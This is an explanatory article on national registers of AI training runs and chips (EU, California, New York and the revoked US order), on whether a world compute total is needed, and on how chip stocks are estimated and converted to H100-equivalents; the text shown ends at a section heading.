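# Counting AI Compute Worldwide: National Registers of Chips and Training Runs and the Case for a Global Total

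## What a compute register records and what governments collect today

A compute register is an official record of the computing power used for artificial intelligence. It may list the specialised chips that supply that power or the training runs that use it. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law requiring the companies that build the largest AI models to report to an official body, and the US federal government had a broader reporting requirement for about fifteen months. Each government wrote its rules separately and for its own purposes. Most of the entries that governments collect today contain no amount of compute, so they could not be added into a world total even if every country kept a register.

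### Runs, chips and clusters

The AI models these laws cover are very large sets of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model data and adjusts the parameters so that the model learns from it. A training run is one such process from start to finish.

Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, while computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two are easy to confuse. A guide to the EU rules from the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), gives the unit of training compute as "floating point operations per second", which is a unit of speed.

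*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) relates chips to training compute using the Nvidia A100, a chip that AI developers use for training. The A100 is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s, so one running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. EU notification begins at 10^25 FLOP, which would take one A100 about a thousand years, or 4,400 of them twelve weeks. Reaching 10^26 FLOP, the figure in the American laws, in twelve weeks would take 44,000 chips. Real runs need more chips or more time because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

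No single chip can finish such a job, so developers connect thousands of chips with fast network links into a cluster and divide the work among them. Many developers don't own a cluster and instead rent one over the network from a company called a compute provider. A developer may therefore be based in one country and train its model on chips that are owned by a company in a second country and located in a third.

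### Two kinds of register

A chip register lists AI chips with their owners and, in some designs, their locations. A run register lists large training runs, with the developer and the compute used for each.

If a firm owns 4,400 A100s, a chip register lists 4,400 chips under the firm's name, whether it uses them to train one model of 10^25 FLOP, train fifty small ones or answer customers' questions, or leaves them switched off. A run register would list the large model and its 10^25 FLOP, even if the firm had rented every chip, and would omit the small models if each fell below the reporting threshold. Calculating one record from the other requires knowing how many hours the chips ran, how fast and on what work.

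Either kind of register can in principle produce a total. A run register's total is the sum of the FLOP recorded for its runs. A chip register's total requires converting chips of different speeds into a common unit before adding them. In both cases, every entry needs a quantity, and different registers need to define an entry the same way.

### What sets off a legal duty

All of these laws rest on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty applies. Heim and Koessler give three reasons for choosing compute: it tends to rise with a model's capabilities, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as compute providers can check it without seeing trade secrets. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, makes much the same case. Heim is an author of both works,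 so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Both treat the threshold as a first filter that picks out the models that deserve scrutiny, which Erben and colleagues would limit to the 10 to 20 most advanced. Closer examination then settles what the developer must do. The filter only requires knowing whether a model is above the threshold, which probably explains why lawmakers who put compute thresholds into statute so seldom asked for the amount of compute itself.

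The EU's AI Act counts a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a possible source of systemic risk. Its provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks. The rule applies whatever the provider's revenue, and the Commission can also include models on other technical criteria. Erben and colleagues wrote that the timing of the notification still needed clarifying, and proposed that providers notify the office when they commit resources to pre-training, the large initial phase of a run. The record is still incomplete. According to WilmerHale, the duties began on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later, but providers whose models were already on the market by the first date have until August 2027 to comply.

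EU rules also apply to companies that alter somebody else's model. As a rule of thumb, a company becomes the provider of the altered model if altering it took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the original figure is unavailable and the model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

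California set its threshold ten times higher. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then convened a working group to develop a framework, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The result, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), became law on 29 September 2025 and has been in force since January 2026. It applies to any "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. It imposes heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

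New York adopted both numbers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Only large frontier developers have to register. A start-up with revenue of $100 million and a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would have to report serious incidents but would not appear in the register. Accredited New York universities doing academic research are exempt, and so is Empire AI, a consortium named in the state's economic development law.

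Illinois joins them at the start of 2027 with SB 315. The Paypers (2026) describes its requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance.

The 2023 US federal reporting requirement was broader than any of these. Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about ongoing or planned development of models above 10^26 operations, how they protected the model weights (the file of trained parameters) and what their safety testing had found. It also required reports on the mere possession of computing clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s. A cluster of that size, equal to about 320,000 A100s, could perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at its rated speed. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the only American reporting requirement that covered hardware as well as models.

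Heim and Koessler point to an early draft of a Chinese national AI law that used training compute as one of several criteria for "critical AI", which would have needed stricter safety and security measures. A draft adds no entries to a register, but this one shows that compute thresholds also appeal to lawyers outside the EU and the US.

| Law and status in late 2026 | What triggers the duty | What goes on record | Who receives it |
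|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: in application since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Compute: more than 10^25 FLOP | Models, each with a notification within two weeks | The Commission's AI Office |
| California SB 53: in force since January 2026 | Compute: more than 10^26 operations. Heavier duties: compute plus revenue above $500 million | Public reports on models at release; confidential reports on incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | The public for release reports; the state's Office of Emergency Services for the rest |
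| New York RAISE Act: registration open, in force from January 2027 | For registration: more than 10^26 operations plus revenue above $500 million | Developers: names, addresses, owners, contacts | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the public sees a list of filers |
| US Executive Order 14110: October 2023 to January 2025 | Compute: runs above 10^26 operations. Capacity: clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s | Planned and ongoing development of models; large clusters | The federal government |

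### What an entry contains

The EU's law is the closest to a register of training runs of any law in force or about to be. A notification that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP gives only a minimum. If twenty models are notified, their combined compute is at least 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and one of them alone could have used more than that. But providers must also keep technical documentation of compute usage, make it available to regulators, and record how they arrived at their estimate, which may be off by up to 30%. The AI Office should therefore be able to obtain a usable figure for each notified model.

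Those figures would still cover only models on the European market, a smaller set than all large runs. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. A developer anywhere in the world can finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, study the model in its own laboratory and never sell it in Europe, and the run will not appear in the EU record. Coverage also depends on where a model is sold rather than where it was trained, so a model trained in France but sold only in Texas would appear to fall outside the record.

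California's record contains no compute figure. Before or when it releases a model, a frontier developer must publish the release date, the supported languages and output types, the intended uses, any restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the state's portal, which receives confidential reports of safety incidents and periodic summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their own models. The law applies to developers that cross 10^26 operations, but they don't have to report how far past that threshold they went.

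New York's register, as officials and journalists call it, is a list of companies. The entries listed in the statute, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), are the developer's names, the addresses of its main office and New York offices, its significant owners and three points of contact. A developer that has trained one model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP gets one line, and so does a developer that has trained ten models with 10^27 FLOP each, about ninety times as much compute in all. Adding up the lines gives a number of companies, and adding the same list from fifty other states or countries would count some companies many times.

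New York could change this fairly easily. The statute requires disclosure statements to contain "all the information required by the office", which seems to let the office add a compute figure to the form without a new law. The office is part of the state's financial regulator, which is used to asking firms for numbers. The figure should already exist, because National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) advises developers to record their "computing assumptions" in a memorandum on whether the Act covers them. For now, the company keeps that memorandum in its files and gives the state its address but not its compute figure.

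Three invented developers illustrate how much compute today's records capture. Alder, a large company, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and sells it in France, California and New York. Birch trains one with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it only in the EU. Cedar, also large, trains one with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in California and keeps it for its own research. The three runs total 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU's AI Office has notifications for Alder and Birch and can request documentation for their models, which together used 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP. California has a public report on Alder's model and Cedar's summaries of the risks of internal use, but neither includes a compute figure. New York has Alder's name and address. Someone with access to all three governments' records could account for about two thirds of the compute, using only the EU's records. They could infer that Cedar had trained a large model,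 since a company that files risk summaries in California has presumably used more than 10^26 FLOP in a training run.

The laws also differ in what they count. The two American states count "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler note that most AI training now uses floating-point arithmetic, so the gap is small, but they expect this could change. The states also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which refine a trained model, when the developer itself does this training. A recital of the AI Act, which explains the law's intent, adds the compute used to generate synthetic training data. A developer could therefore correctly report different totals for the same model under the American and European laws.

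### Who may read the records and pass them on

Much of what the American states collect is secret by law. In California, incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers may also black out trade secrets in the documents they publish, as long as they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. New York has the same redaction rule and exempts the same kinds of report from disclosure, but it publishes the names of registered developers, without their contact details.

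Sharing a record with another government is a separate matter from publishing it. California's officials may send incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but the list does not include foreign governments. New York's RAISE Act is more loosely worded and lets the office send incident reports and risk summaries, but no other documents, to "other governmental entities". The office may consider risks to trade secrets and national security when deciding whether to send them. The act's definitions do not say whether a foreign regulator counts as a governmental entity, so it is unclear whether the office could share these documents with, say, the AI Office in Brussels.

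## Which questions need a world total

Governments that have promised developers confidentiality need a good reason to pool their records. The obvious reason would be a question that matters to them but that none of them can answer from its own register. One idea from law and one from economics help identify such questions.

### When a task should move up a level

Subsidiarity is the principle that a task belongs to the lowest level of government that can do it well. Under the Treaty on European Union, the EU may act in a field it shares with its members only if they can't achieve the aim well enough on their own and the EU can do better because of the action's scale or effects. By the same principle, a town runs its own rubbish collection, because doing it badly mostly harms the town itself. Cleaning a river that crosses a border falls to a higher level of government, because a town upstream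 can let its waste flow to its neighbours.

Whether the lower level can do a job depends partly on how separate efforts combine. Economists have studied this for public goods, things such as clean air that benefit people whether or not they helped to pay. They traditionally assumed that contributions add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the result equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest. If three countries contribute 5, 3 and 1, the result is 9 when contributions add up, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 5 under the best-shot rule.

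Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods along the same lines. The Carnegie Council's page for his talk, also titled *Why Cooperate?* (2007), lists some examples. Mitigating climate change depends on the sum, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Eradicating polio depends on the weakest link, because a virus that survives in one country can spread again from there. Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful mission, whoever launches it. The list also includes coordinating international time, which works only if countries use the same standard. A world total of compute would also need a common standard.

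The rule also affects how hard countries try. Hirshleifer found that groups fall short of what they need by less under the weakest-link rule than under simple addition, and by more under the best-shot rule. When the result equals the smallest contribution, a country that holds back also spoils the result for itself, but when one good effort is enough, each country can wait for another to make it. This reasoning assumes that every country wants the result, but a government hiding a large training run doesn't want a complete register.

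### Applying the test

Whether a developer must file a safety report is a question for a national register or, in the United States, a state one. The answer depends on how much compute the developer used, whether it does business in the state and, for some duties, its revenue. Some of these facts may concern other countries, because the training run may have taken place abroad and the revenue may come from foreign affiliates. But the developer knows all of them and the state can demand them, so other countries' records would not change the answer.

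The EU's one-third rule for altered models comes closer to needing foreign records, because a foreign developer may not disclose how much compute the original model used. But the EU sets a default threshold for such cases, so a company can apply the rule without that figure.

Whether any training run in the world has passed an agreed limit is harder to establish. A single register entry above the limit shows that one has, but showing that none has requires a record from every country where such a run could have taken place. Suppose forty countries agree that no run may exceed 10^27 FLOP, and thirty-nine report that none has. If the fortieth has only a few thousand chips, too few for such a run, the thirty-nine reports are enough. If it has several hundred thousand, the reports show only that no run in the other thirty-nine countries exceeded the limit.

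How many countries matter therefore depends on where the limit is. According to Erben and colleagues, an Nvidia H100 performs close to 10^15 FLOP/s in the number format that developers commonly use for training, and large runs typically achieve between 20% and 60% of the rated speed. They also report that nobody expects a run to last longer than a year. At 40% of rated speed, these are the numbers of H100s that could reach three possible limits:

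| Agreed limit | Chips needed for a 12-week run | Chips needed for a one-year run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,400 | 790 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 34,000 | 7,900 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 340,000 | 79,000 |

A training limit of 10^27 FLOP concerns the few countries with very large clusters, while a limit of 10^25 concerns any country where one organisation can obtain several hundred chips and run them for a year. A treaty with a low limit therefore needs many more members before anyone can trust a report that nobody has exceeded it.

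To calculate its share of the world's chips, a country needs a world total as well as its own register's count, and no country has that total. Suppose a country counts 2 million chips and the other registers add up to 8 million, all converted to a common unit. Its share appears to be 2 in 10, or 20%. If a country without a register holds another 2.5 million, the true share is 2 in 12.5, or 16%. The missing chips cause only a limited error in the share, provided that somebody can estimate roughly how many there are, but the same gap would make a "no" to the previous question worthless.

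Growth is even easier to estimate from incomplete records. If the missing countries always hold a tenth of the world's chips, a true rise from 10 million to 20 million appears in the registers as a rise from 9 million to 18 million, which is also a doubling. But if the missing countries joined in the second year, the registers would show a rise from 9 million to 20 million, or 2.2 times as many chips. A published trend therefore has to compare the same countries in both years.

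Regulators may soon need one more figure from abroad, the size of the world's largest training run. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26, each with 90% confidence. A threshold that moved with the largest run, to cover every model within a factor of ten of it, would catch a steady 14 to 16 new models a year in the paper's median forecast. Erben and colleagues want regulators to examine 10 to 20, and suggest a moving threshold as one way to do this.

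A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run depends only on that run, so missing registers in small countries don't affect it. If the largest known run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. If a laboratory abroad has secretly completed a run of 3 × 10^27, the threshold should have been 3 × 10^26, and the regulator has examined too many models, which is fairly harmless. It would be worse if a developer exaggerated its largest run, because that would raise the threshold and exempt other models from scrutiny. Erben and colleagues warn that leading laboratories could disclose information strategically for such purposes, and suggest following the general trend among large runs as a more robust alternative. A regulator could estimate that trend from public information without a global register, though less reliably.

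### The case for keeping registers national

Some of the best-known proposals are for national registers. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes that each government register models above roughly the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Developers would confidentially disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not have to hand over the model itself or the data files. The US could run its register from a secure office in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security. The proposal requires no treaty or new safety standards. The paper compares the register to the registration of corporations, securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

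The proposal gets its force from a ban on using unregistered models, which would apply to customers as well as developers. A hospital in Canada, for example, could not buy a service based on a model missing from the Canadian register, even if the developer had trained it in a country with no AI law. The developer would have to register to keep its Canadian customers. A government with a large market could therefore collect entries for most of the world's commercial models without any other government's help.

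*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) works out the design in more detail. Hadfield is a co-author, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated, so the paper develops the first proposal and is not an independent endorsement. Developers would register a model before releasing it, check the entry twice a year and pay a fine set as a percentage of turnover if they failed to comply. Each entry would include the compute used for training, retraining and post-training, the figure missing from the American state laws. The registers would be national but follow international standards, so governments could combine them later if they found a reason to.

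The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's speed as a multiple of one H100's. All five companies are American, so the US government could register most of the world's AI compute by collecting reports from them alone. Other American owners would raise that share. For example, xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis by July 2024, according to Erben and colleagues.

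A Chinese register that covered Chinese owners would cover much of the remainder. If the US and China each kept a register and compared their largest entries, they would probably cover most frontier training, since few organisations elsewhere can afford it. Two governments can agree on definitions more easily than a hundred can, and each would have a strong interest in knowing what the other was doing. On this view, a global institution would add cost, delay and some risk of leaks to collect records of runs too small to matter.

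### Hosting abroad, China and growth elsewhere

Epoch AI's figure measures ownership, so it doesn't show how much of the 71% is in the US. That is a limited problem for an American register, because the US can require American companies to report their data centres abroad. The 2023 executive order also required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their chips. European regulators are in a weaker position. Around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, as Erben and colleagues point out, so a regulator in Brussels checking a developer's figure against its compute provider's records would often depend on another government. American reach also doesn't extend to chips abroad that American companies neither own nor operate, such as a cluster that a foreign state buys for itself.

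Concentration also has a drawback, because a government that can register most of the world's chips can also decide to stop, as the US did when President Trump revoked the executive order. Other countries would have no say in whether most of the world's chips were counted.

The five companies' share leaves 29% for all other American companies, China and everyone else. Epoch AI's data include chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, but Epoch warns that the data don't capture all ownership. Unlisted chips could belong to the five companies or to others, so the five companies' true share could be somewhat higher or lower. Leaving China out of a world total would cause an error that an estimate could reduce, but an agreed limit that left China out would not work. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the 29% would be 5.8 million, enough for about seventeen clusters that could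 each complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in twelve weeks. A country with 2% of the world's chips would have 400,000, enough for one such cluster.

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, reaches a similar conclusion for political reasons. Its paper *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management* proposes that the G7 countries set up a consortium open to all states, because cohesive international action on extreme risks would be impossible without major countries outside the G7, such as China. Members would register the location and capacity of large clusters, changes of ownership and the customers given access. The consortium would publish a yearly report on the compute available worldwide and its expected growth, which no national register is designed to do. But registration would be required only for clusters located or operating in member states, so until China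 joined, the consortium's world total would be based partly on estimates, much as Epoch AI's is.

Growth elsewhere weakens the two-state argument more slowly. Erben and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million and that computing gets about 1.35 times cheaper every year. If that continued for five years, the same run would cost about $1.6 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $16 million, down from $70 million. Many more companies, universities and governments could then pay for a run that today's laws treat as exceptional. Kumar and Manning expect more developers at the largest scale and mention Mistral, a French company, among the newcomers. The five American companies' share of chips rose over the same period, so a few developers may continue to dominate the frontier while many more exceed any fixed limit. An agreement between two states would work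 well for a high limit or one that moves with the frontier, but less well over time for a fixed limit of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

National registers also leave out models that the use ban can't reach because the developer sells only in other countries or, like Cedar in the earlier example, keeps the model for itself. Hadfield and colleagues expected only that governments would gain a view of "at least good faith" developments around the world.

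Even a good national register may omit data needed for a total. To save paperwork, McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and keep full information only for the most capable model on each important measure. If a family consists of models trained with 6, 2 and 1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the largest leads on every measure, the register might hold details of only the largest. Its entries would then add up to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, although training the three models took 9 × 10^26. The register would still contain everything needed for its intended purpose of knowing what the most capable models can do.

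### Whether compute is the right thing to count

All of this assumes that compute is worth counting. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) restates the objection in several parts. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, or refine an existing model with less than 1% of the compute used for its main training phase. A model can also perform much better if it uses more compute when answering, for instance by producing many answers and selecting the best, which adds nothing to its training compute.

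Erben and colleagues report that, across 231 language models, those trained with more compute were better at predicting the next piece of text, which is what the main phase of training teaches. But compute is less closely linked to average scores on existing tests, and it is a poor guide to performance on any single task. One model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a set of school mathematics problems after extra training that used about 2% of its original compute. Models had previously needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80% on the same test.

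They answer each of Hooker's objections. They accept that small models will catch up with older large ones, but say the EU needn't lower its threshold each time, because the Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities. They respond to the criticism that 10^25 and 10^26 are arbitrary by saying that regulators should explain their choice and set the number so that it picks out the most advanced models. They propose regular reviews to keep the number from going out of date. Their scheme excludes compute used to generate answers, because that depends on the people who use the model, unless the developer makes it part of training.

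These replies work if the threshold is a filter, because the Commission can still catch a dangerous small model another way. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, also defends thresholds as a trigger for closer examination that needs regular updating. Heim is an author of this paper too, so it is not independent support. Erben and colleagues, who also defend thresholds, concede that the method would fail altogether if developers stopped training larger models from scratch and kept improving old ones with little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, though they noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on later training.

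Whether a global limit should be based on compute is disputed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes compute thresholds for pausing development, arguing that tests of a finished model can't reveal dangers nobody has thought to test for. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute is too imperfect a guide to risk to decide whether a dangerous activity may go ahead. The EU's second route, examining and designating individual models, isn't available globally because no authority can do this in a country that hasn't agreed to it. If an agreement limits only compute, a developer that gets the same capabilities from less compute still complies. The choice of compute as a measure therefore matters most for a global limit, which is also the question that most clearly needs every country's records.

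The dispute also affects what a world total should contain. A hundred runs of 10^25 FLOP add up to the same total as one run of 10^27. If compute is even a rough guide to capability, the single large run is the one to worry about, and a total without a list of the largest runs could hide it. Dates matter as well. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every year, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024. Heim and Koessler consider effective compute, which adjusts for such improvements, a highly promising measure. There is no agreed rate for the adjustment, so a register would do better to record the raw figure and the date and let users convert them.

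Compute used to run models affects registers of training runs and registers of chips differently. In their forecast, Kumar and Manning assume that training publicly released models takes 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after. These shares come from another forecaster's scenario, not from measurements. They also expect total AI compute to grow about 4.1 times a year. If the total is 100 units in 2026, training the released models takes 40. In 2027 the total is 410 units and training them takes 123. A complete register of those runs would show growth of about 3.1 times, and the share of compute it left out would rise from 60% to 70%.

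A chip register doesn't have this problem. Hooker's objection doesn't apply to the share-of-chips question either, because that question isn't about what any model can do. A government might want the answer for reasons unrelated to dangerous models. CFG, for instance, worries that an unequal distribution of compute holds back research, education and employment in poorer regions.

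## Counting the world's AI chips

Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips. Published totals are top-down estimates. Researchers take the chipmakers' sales, work out how many chips those sales represent, and divide them among owners or countries. Proposed chip registers would count from the bottom up. Manufacturers would report each chip by its serial number, and later owners would report buying, selling or scrapping it. Both methods require adding together chips that differ widely in speed.

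### Adding unlike chips

A chip can process numbers faster when it stores them in fewer bits, though this makes them less precise. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

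Epoch chose 8-bit numbers because it understands that the major laboratories now use them for both training and inference (running a finished model). The choice rarely changes a chip's value relative to the H100, because most chips, including the H100, run twice as fast with half the bits. But some older chips run no faster. Google rates its TPU v4 at 275 trillion operations per second at both 16 and 8 bits, whereas the H100 performs 990 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. A TPU v4 therefore counts as 0.28 of an H100 at 16 bits and 0.14 at 8 bits.

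Suppose three countries each have one type of chip. The table converts their stocks using the speeds that Nvidia and Google publish.

| Country and stock | Speed per chip at 8 bits and 16 bits (trillion operations per second) | H100-equivalents at 8 bits | H100-equivalents at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 400,000 H100s | 1,979 and 990 | 400,000 (52%) | 400,000 (44%) |
| B: 100,000 TPU v7s | 4,614 and 2,307 | 233,000 (30%) | 233,000 (26%) |
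| C: 1,000,000 TPU v4s | 275 and 275 | 139,000 (18%) | 278,000 (30%) |
| Total | | 772,000 | 911,000 |

Changing from 8 bits to 16 raises the total by 18%, even though the chips are the same, and moves C ahead of B. Counting chips without converting them would give C two thirds of the total.

The countries also have to read the data sheets the same way. Nvidia's headline 8-bit speed for the H100 is 3,958 trillion operations per second, which assumes the chip can skip half the arithmetic because many of the numbers are zero. Epoch uses the figure without this shortcut. If A used the headline figure for its own chips and divided by Epoch's, it would report 800,000 H100-equivalents.

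Arithmetic speed is also a poor guide to performance on some kinds of work. Epoch's second measure, the Inference Performance Index, estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model carries out long tasks as an agent. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that the model in the test case already has 262,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in memory and processes about 1,000 new ones per request. The result therefore depends on memory and the links between chips as well as on arithmetic.

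On this index, one GB300 from Nvidia's Blackwell generation is worth eight H200s, a much larger advantage than it has in 8-bit speed. The world's stock grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 by the index, and 2.6 times by 8-bit speed. Blackwell chips supplied 73% of the total by the index and 50% by 8-bit speed. But when Epoch tested the index with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 handled about half the predicted load.

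Epoch AI considers H100-equivalents most accurate for training, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. The measure therefore suits the questions about training limits better than questions about how many people a country's chips can serve. As with training compute, it is better for a register to store the raw facts, here the model and number of chips, because nobody could recover the 16-bit figures in the table from a register that stored only the 8-bit ones.

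### Estimating the total from sales

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Most of it comes from Nvidia, which reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, mainly using executives' remarks to investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. For H100s and H200s sold in 2024, it uses a price of $25,000 to $32,000, so each $10 billion of sales represents 310,000 to 400,000 chips. It then multiplies the number of chips of each model by that model's speed to get the compute.

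Shipment figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provide a check on Epoch's model. Up to October 2025, excluding China, they came to 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The two errors nearly cancel, so the model's total number of chips was only 2% too low. But a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, so in H100-equivalents the model was about 7% too low. Huang had spoken of 6 million Blackwells because he was counting the two pieces of silicon inside each one, so a register would need to define what counts as one chip.

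There is less evidence for other makers. Google doesn't disclose how many of its TPU chips it buys, so Epoch estimates what Google pays Broadcom, which helps design them, and divides by a price per chip based on the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. Epoch is least confident in its figure for Amazon. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* starts from two data centres with an estimated 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips and assumes that these are perhaps half of all Trainium2s, for a total of 2.6 million. A share of 40% would give 3.25 million, and 60% about 2.2 million.

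Most of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals run from roughly two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. For Google's TPUs, the interval at the end of 2025 was 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The difference of 1.4 million is enough for four clusters that could each complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in twelve weeks, so sales estimates can't be used to tell whether a cluster of that size is missing from the records.

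Epoch's estimates are more reliable for owners' shares than for their total holdings, because the owners' figures have some errors in common. If Epoch has overestimated Nvidia's output by 10%, it has overestimated the holdings of all Nvidia's customers by about the same proportion. Correcting the error would hardly change their shares of Nvidia's chips, and would change their shares of all chips a little more.

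More recent figures imply a much larger total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), published in April, gives Google about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. Voronoi's chart *Ranked* implies that the five largest makers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of that year. According to Epoch AI, the compute sold per quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Adding two more quarters of sales at that growth rate brings the total to about 33 million by mid-2026. Alternatively, subtracting sales from the second half of 2025 gives the mid-2025 total, and multiplying that by 2.6, the stock's annual growth, gives 31 million for mid-2026. The two calculations share most of their inputs, so their agreement shows only that Epoch's figures are consistent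 with one another.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the total among companies. Its estimates for the big cloud companies rely on analysts' figures and the companies' capital spending. It lists customers it can't identify under "Other" and assigns rented chips to the company that owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate dataset of who uses the chips.

Epoch AI can locate some chips from the buildings that house them. By September 2026, its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. In October it also published estimates based on customs records and Chinese production. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the US and about 10% in China. Epoch's ownership figures, which leave out smuggled chips, assign only about 5% to Chinese companies. Banyan Hill's *Chart of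 the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the customs estimates, puts China's share at 18% by number of chips.

### Sold, installed, idle, retired and planned

Epoch tries to count chips that are ready for use, whether or not anyone has installed them. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Assembly, delivery and installation can delay their use by weeks or months. If none of the chips shipped in the last quarter of 2025 were running by the end of the year, about 15.5 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents would have been in use. The total excludes chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold.

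Epoch doesn't explicitly subtract retired chips either. This matters little while sales grow quickly, because at 2.5-fold growth a year, chips more than three years old make up only about 6% of everything ever sold. If growth settled at 1.5-fold a year, they would make up about 30%. Owners may also pass old chips on instead of scrapping them, so a register should remove a chip only once it has been destroyed or damaged beyond repair.

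Suppose a country's companies have bought 1 million H100-equivalents. They have scrapped 50,000, are waiting to install 150,000, and have installed but switched off 100,000. They have also announced data centres for 600,000 more. The country could report 1 million sold, 950,000 in existence, 800,000 installed, 700,000 running or, with the announced data centres, 1.55 million. A country asking whether its neighbour could have completed a large run last year needs the installed figure for that year. To judge what its neighbour could do next year, it also needs to count the uninstalled and planned chips.

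Idle chips matter for a training limit because their owner can start using them. Owners can fairly easily prove that uninstalled chips are idle. AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment, so chips stacked on a table are plainly not running, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out. Installed chips that are switched off would need closer watching.

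### The ranking that gives the US 39.6 million

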